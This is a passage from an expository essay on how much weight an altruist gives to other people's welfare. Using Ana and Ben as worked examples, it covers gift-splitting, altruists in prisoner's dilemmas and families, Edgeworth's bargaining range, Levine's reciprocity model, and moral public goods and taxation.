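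Separability doesn't support every kind of constancy. Tarsney and colleagues note that separability, together with other plausible conditions, leads to a sum in which a function may first be applied to each person's welfare. Ana could therefore give more weight to a unit of welfare for someone who is badly off, but she couldn't give Ben less weight as the number of people like him grows.

In practice, the square-root rule may be almost the same as a constant weight. If 8 billion other people have an average welfare of 50, T is 400 billion and the weight on each of them is about 0.0000008. No gift Ana could make would noticeably change that weight. If each life is worth 40 units, she should die to save about 1.3 million people. Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result about ranking whole populations in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). When a large enough number of people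 are unaffected by a choice, many rules that violate separability give the same verdicts as rules that add up people's welfare. They argue that the real unaffected population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, partly because it includes everyone who has already died.

### Splitting one gift into a hundred

A weight that depends on how many people a choice affects has a different problem. Suppose Ana gives a stranger a weight of 0.1 when she is helping one person and 0.01 each when she is helping a hundred, which is the Becker and Barro pattern with an ε of 0.5. If she could give a hundred people 1 unit each by giving up 5 units, she would refuse, because their gains are worth only 100 × 0.01 = 1 to her. But if she could help the same people one at a time, giving up 0.05 units for each, she would accept every time, because each gain is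 worth 0.1 to her. After a hundred of these choices, she would have given up 5 units and each person would have gained 1 unit, which is the outcome she refused.

| People per offer | Weight on each | Value to Ana | What she gives up | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Accept |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Indifferent |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Refuse |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 5 | Refuse |

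A fundraiser could therefore get Ana to give by sending a hundred letters, each about a different person, instead of one letter about all hundred. Suppose that after she has made the hundred small gifts, someone offers her 2 units to undo them all at once. She accepts, because the hundred people's losses together count for only 1 unit. She is then 3 units worse off than before she gave, and nobody else is better off.

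Under the same pattern, she would do harm on a large scale that she would refuse to do on a small one. She would take 3 units for herself if a hundred people each lost 1, because their losses count for 1 in total. But she wouldn't take 0.03 units if one person lost 1, because that loss counts for 0.1.

Many people seem to have preferences like these. Schumacher and colleagues had 383 students in Munich choose how much of a good to provide to one recipient, when each unit took money from everyone in a group of payers. In games where the chooser had nothing to gain, students provided about a third less when there were three payers than when there was one. Adding more payers made no further difference, although each payer still lost the same amount per unit. Students provided an average of 3.32 units with six payers and 3.40 with forty. Schumacher and colleagues explain this with a function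 in which the weight on the whole group rises and then levels off as the group grows. A person with such preferences might give money to a needy stranger and also evade taxes, since each taxpayer loses very little.

Ana could avoid the splitting problem by counting everyone she helps over her whole life as one group. If she expects to help 10,000 people, she gives each a weight of 0.1/√10,000 = 0.001, whether the offers arrive singly or together. But her weight is then constant again, and she has to guess the number of people in advance. The square-root rule also avoids the problem, because it depends only on how well off everyone ends up, so dividing an offer into parts can't change which final outcome she prefers. But under that rule she has to let unaffected people influence her choices.

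If Ana's reason for letting the weight fall is to protect herself, she could instead keep it constant and adopt the minimum that Blackorby and colleagues proposed for a person's own welfare, refusing to fall below it however many people would benefit. The minimum stays the same whether she gives up 5 units at once or 0.05 units a hundred times, and it doesn't depend on how happy the Egyptians were. Blackorby and colleagues, who combine the minimum with a weight of 1, show that lowering the minimum never leads to a worse act by the utilitarian standard. But once Ana reaches her minimum, she would refuse to give up another 0.05 units to save a million people, so she needs to set it low enough that she could defend refusing.

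## Allowing for other people's weights

The strangers whose gains can outweigh Ana's have altruism weights too, and the effects of her weight often depend on theirs. Two people who care about each other usually do better than two egoists, but in some situations they do worse.

### Altruists in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 3 units of welfare if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each puts weight *a* on the other's welfare.

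| If Ben | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Ana cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3a | 5 | a is above 2/3 |
| Defects | 5a | 1 + a | a is above 1/4 |

Both players defect if their weights are below 1/4, for a total of 2 units, and both cooperate if their weights are above 2/3, for a total of 6. Between those weights, each wants to do the opposite of the other. At a weight of 0.5, each would rather defect against a cooperator, which is worth 5 to them, than cooperate with a defector, which is worth 2.5. If they can't agree on who defects, they may each choose at random. When both cooperate with probability 2/3, neither has a reason to change, the average total is about 5.1 units, and both defect one time in nine.

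The cutoffs depend on the payoffs. If a lone cooperator gets nothing, a prisoner's dilemma remains a dilemma at weight a when the payoffs from cooperating together and from defecting together both lie between a/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + a) of what a lone defector gets. At a weight of 0.5 the limits are one third and two thirds. At 0.9 they are about 0.47 and 0.53, so two devoted friends would still defect if a lone defector got 100, a lone cooperator got 0, and each got 52 for cooperating together or 48 for defecting together. The two limits meet only at a weight of 1, which is also the only weight at which Parfit's two parents are safe.

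Tilley (1999), in *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, explains why two people who give each other's gains the same weight as their own cannot face a prisoner's dilemma. They rank every outcome in the same order, and the dilemma requires their rankings to differ. They need not be utilitarians, since they could be impartial towards each other and indifferent to everyone else.

But the remedy is fragile, and it can fail even when people are too generous. In Tilley's example, two people each give their own gain a weight of 0.45 and the other's 0.55, an altruism weight of about 1.22. Each can choose a modest option or a self-sacrificing one. If both choose the modest option, each gets $20. If only one makes the sacrifice, that person gets nothing and the other gets $40. If both do, each gets $19. Each prefers to make the sacrifice whatever the other does, so they end up with $19 each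 when they could have had $20. Tilley is responding to the common complaint that prisoner's dilemmas have little relevance to real life because real people aren't purely selfish. Some concern for others isn't enough to prevent these dilemmas, and few people have exactly the right amount.

### When moderate altruism does harm

Equal weights can also create a coordination problem that egoists would not have. In another of Tilley's games, two people get $9 each if they choose the same option, C or D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $10 and the other gets nothing. Egoists both choose C, because it pays more whatever the other does. Impartial altruists care only about the total, which is $18 if they match and $10 if they don't, and nothing in the payoffs favours matching on C over matching on D. If each picks at random, the average total is $14. Weights well below equality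 can create the same problem, since any weight above 1/9 makes D the better reply to D.

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006), the economist Kenneth Corts concludes from a simple model that altruism can create coordination problems of this kind. He also concludes that people who care about each other, but less than they care about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than egoists even when coordination is easy.

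For example, Ben decides whether to take a job, and his sister Ana then decides whether to support him. He needs no support if he works.

| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben works | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Ben is idle and Ana supports him | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Ben is idle and Ana refuses | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Ana supports an idle Ben if 7 + 8a is more than 10, so her weight a must be above 0.375. If Ben knows she will support him, he stays idle when 8 + 7a is more than 6 + 10a, so his weight must be below 0.667. If both have the same weight, between 0.375 and 0.667, their total is 15. The total would be 16 if both were egoists, because Ben would have to work. It would also be 16 if both had a weight of 0.8, because Ben would work to spare his sister the expense.

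### Altruism inside families

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argued that altruists are often easy to exploit, and that this can lead a family to behave in ways that leave every member worse off. They were criticising the common assumption among economists that altruism makes families work better.

One reason is that an altruist may waste resources to prevent exploitation later. Suppose that before Ben decides about the job, Ana could tie up her savings in a purchase that leaves her 1 unit worse off and unable to support him. Ben would then work, leaving her with 9 units and him with 6. At a weight of 0.5, she values this outcome at 12 and supporting him at 11, so she makes the purchase. Her lost unit benefits nobody, and she wouldn't have needed to give it up if Ben had known that she didn't care about him.

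Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruists struggle to enforce agreements because they are reluctant to punish betrayal. Suppose Ana plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 every week against a selfish partner. Two egoists could cooperate if each threatened to defect for good once the other defected, provided they cared enough about future weeks. With a weight of 0.3 on her partner's payoff, Ana can't make this threat believable. Once he defects, cooperating is worth 1.5 to her and defecting only 1.3, so she goes on cooperating, and he gets 5 every week while she gets 0.

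Whether a selfish relative exploits an altruist may depend on who acts first, but economists have two opposite accounts of how. In the "Samaritan's dilemma", the altruist does badly if she acts last, as Ana does with Ben. In Becker's "rotten kid theorem", acting last protects her, because a selfish child then has a reason to increase the family income that she will share out. Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, finds the condition that separates the two cases. An altruist who acts last can get the outcome she likes best only if the selfish person can't change how much she must give up to raise his welfare by a unit. Maya and her single recipient, who in effect share one pot of money, meet this condition because a dollar from her is always a dollar to him. Ana and Ben don't meet it, because her money does nothing for him while he has a job, but 3 units from her bring him 8 once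 he is idle.

### Edgeworth's narrowing range

In a footnote on sympathy, Edgeworth concluded more hopefully that as two parties give more weight to each other's welfare, the range of bargains they might strike narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility. He called this range the contract curve, the settlements that the two parties could not both improve on. Egoists might settle anywhere along it, depending on their stubbornness and skill at haggling.

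Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing £100 and each person's welfare is the square root of what they get. If both are egoists, every division is on the curve, since any change makes one of them worse off. If Ana puts a weight of a on Ben's welfare, the division she likes best gives her 100/(1 + a²) pounds. At a weight of 0.5 this is £80. If she had £90, she would willingly give Ben £10, so no division that gives her more than £80 is on the curve. The same limit applies to Ben if he puts a weight of 0.5 on Ana's welfare.

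| Weight of both | Ana's possible share | Lowest possible total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 to £100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | £20 to £80 | 13.4 |
| 0.8 | £39 to £61 | 14.1 |
| 1 | £50 | 14.1 |

*Family Bargaining with Altruism* shows that altruism shrinks the set of possible settlements in every model of cooperative bargaining. These models assume that the parties reach an agreement that can't be improved for all of them. This assumption explains why Edgeworth's conclusion differs from Corts's. People who can make a binding agreement don't end up both defecting, and Ben and Ana could agree in advance that he will work and she will not have to support him. Sympathy then affects only which of the good agreements they choose. When people act separately, it also affects what each can do without being punished.

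Sympathy helps less when only one person has it. If Ana has a weight of 0.5 and Ben is an egoist, her possible share runs from nothing to £80. Edgeworth thought that bargainers with no better principle might split the difference. Two egoists who did so would get £50 each, but Ana would get £40. Total welfare would also fall slightly, from 14.14 to 14.07.

### Matching other people's weights

Ana could protect herself by caring less about people who care little for others. The economist David Levine proposed a formula for this. In the two-person version of the model that Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used to explain laboratory results, the weight that Ana puts on Ben's payoff is:

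weight = (a(Ana) + λ × a(Ben)) / (1 + λ)

Here a(Ana) and a(Ben) measure how altruistic each person is by disposition, from just above −1 for a very spiteful person to just below 1 for a very altruistic one. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much Ana responds to Ben's disposition. If λ is 0, she gives everybody the same weight. If λ is 1, the weight she gives Ben is the average of their dispositions. If λ is 0.5 and Ana's disposition is 0.6, she gives a weight of 0.6 to someone like herself, 0.4 to an egoist and 0.2 to a spiteful person at −0.6. Because the formula uses Ben's disposition and not the weight he puts on her, it avoids the endless feedback that arises when people's utilities contain each other.

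Levine's main evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. In experiments in four countries, most proposers demanded no more than $6, and responders rejected many of the larger demands. Someone who rejects $2 gives it up to deprive the proposer of $8, so their weight on the proposer must be below −0.25.

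Fixed weights can explain the rejections if enough people are spiteful. But the proposers come from the same population as the responders, and people that spiteful should have demanded considerably more than the proposers did. Levine concludes that λ cannot be zero. If λ is above zero, a high demand is a sign of spite, and a responder who has nothing against people in general may reject it. With λ at 0.5, an egoist who believes the proposer's own weight is −0.9 puts a weight of −0.3 on the proposer, and so turns down the $2.

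Levine then used the same spread of dispositions to predict behaviour in a different game, in which two players take turns either grabbing a growing sum of money or passing. Egoists should grab at once, but only 8 per cent of people did. Levine used the last round to estimate how altruistic the altruists were, and the model then predicted the earlier rounds reasonably well without further adjustment. This is good evidence that people respond to what they think of each other, but it covers only small sums between strangers. Levine considers the straight-line formula unsuitable for large stakes.

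Such preferences may also survive evolutionary pressure. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, reports that Sethi and Somanathan found a wide variety of reciprocal strategies that can do so.

As a standard for how to treat people, the formula does protect against selfish partners. In the weekly prisoner's dilemma, Ana's weight of 0.3 was too high for her to punish a selfish partner. With λ at 0.5, her weight on his welfare falls to 0.2. Defecting in return is then worth 1.2 to her and cooperating only 1, so her threat to punish him becomes believable.

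In exchange, she gives up a standard that doesn't depend on her opinion of other people. Suppose she and Ben both have dispositions of 0.6 and a λ of 1, but a misunderstanding leads each to estimate the other's disposition at −0.4. They now give each other a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.6, and each takes the other's resulting coldness as proof that the estimate was right. Some people also have no chance to show what they are like. A newborn has no record of kindness, and a donor in another country can't know how generous a recipient would be with money of their own. A man known to be selfish still feels as much pain from a broken leg as anyone else. And someone whose concern for others depends on how they behave violates the Pareto condition, as Ana's gratitude for a kept secret did.

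Ana can keep a constant weight on other people's welfare and still protect herself by considering how her choices will affect what they do next. At a weight of 0.5, supporting an idle Ben is worth 11 to her and refusing is worth 10, but if he takes a job, the result is worth 13. If refusing once would persuade him to work from then on, she loses 1 now and gains 2 on each later occasion, so she should refuse, even though she cares about him as much as before. This doesn't work on the last occasion, when refusing can gain her nothing later. If both know which occasion is the last, Ben has no reason to take her earlier refusals seriously either. She would then need a promise that she is unwilling to break, or an arrangement that makes the decision for her.

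### Moral public goods

The difference between acting alone and acting together also explains how a rich citizen can support a redistributive law without giving the same money away on her own. Suppose a million people each have $100,000 and put a weight of 0.0001 on each other person's welfare, and a million others live on $1,000. As in Maya's case, welfare is the logarithm of income, so a dollar adds about 0.00001 units of welfare for a rich person and 0.001 for a poor one. None of the rich would give away a dollar on their own, but they would all vote to tax each rich person one dollar and give the money to the poor.

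| Value to one rich person | She gives $1 alone | All million pay $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own loss | −0.00001 | −0.00001 |
| Other taxpayers' losses, weighted | 0 | −0.001 |
| Poor people's gains, weighted | +0.0000001 | +0.1 |

She would support the tax at any weight above about one in a hundred million.

*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, takes the name for such cases from the researcher Paul Christiano. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A moral public good is one that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in a distant country. Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that when poverty falls, "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". This is an unusually strong argument for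 redistribution because it appeals to what the taxpayers themselves want. It does not appeal to true egoists, who would still have to pay.

These voters want a surprisingly high tax. If nobody works less because of it, they would choose a tax of about $49,250 on each rich person, leaving the rich with about $50,750 and the poor with about $50,250. A weight of 0.0001 is tiny, but each voter is choosing for two million others, who together count for 200 times as much as she does. Even at a weight of one in a million, she would vote for a tax of about $32,700. Someone with a constant weight can therefore be almost an egoist as a donor and almost an impartial utilitarian as a voter. Many people give a little to charity and want moderate taxes, and no constant weight in this example produces both.

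The taxpayers could try to do without a government by signing an assurance contract, which binds the signers only if enough people sign. But a contract that requires everyone's signature fails if one person refuses or forgets, and one that requires fewer gives each person a reason to leave it to the others. Forethought models a thousand people who can each pay $1 towards a shared goal, and who value a dollar spent on it at 1 per cent of a dollar spent on themselves. If the contract takes effect when 90 per cent sign, it is worth $9 to each person, but it succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the goal at 0.001 per cent, it is worth $900 to each but almost never succeeds. People could also avoid paying by no longer caring about the goal or, more realistically, by pretending not to. Forethought therefore thinks taxation is the best method available, although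 it makes some people pay for things they don't value.

Alger and Weibull's moral type, who partly considers what would happen if others did the same, would need less forcing to pay. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, models citizens who reason this way when deciding whether to hide income from the tax authorities. In the model, more people then pay, and even a selfish elite finds it worthwhile to spend the money on public services. In the example above, a rich person would not need to care more about the poor than she already does. She would pay her dollar voluntarily if she put a weight of only about one in ten thousand on what would happen if others did the same, and the rest on what would actually happen.

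Bierbrauer, Polborn and colleagues (2026) report in *Morals and the political economy of corrective taxes* that survey respondents with a stronger sense of social responsibility buy fewer polluting goods and also want higher carbon taxes. This fits the idea that one concern lies behind both, but it doesn't test the more distinctive prediction that people who do nothing on their own will still vote for the tax. In their model, welfare falls further if arguments about a moral duty to cut one's carbon footprint polarise the public.

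Voting for the tax doesn't commit anyone to a constant weight. Suppose a voter cares about the average welfare of the other two million people, so her weight on each person shrinks as the population grows. The one-dollar tax raises that average by about 0.0005 units, and she will support it if her weight on the average is above 0.02. People who always give a fixed share of their income are harder to persuade because, as Forethought points out, even an arrangement that multiplies their dollar by a million gives them no reason to contribute a second dollar.
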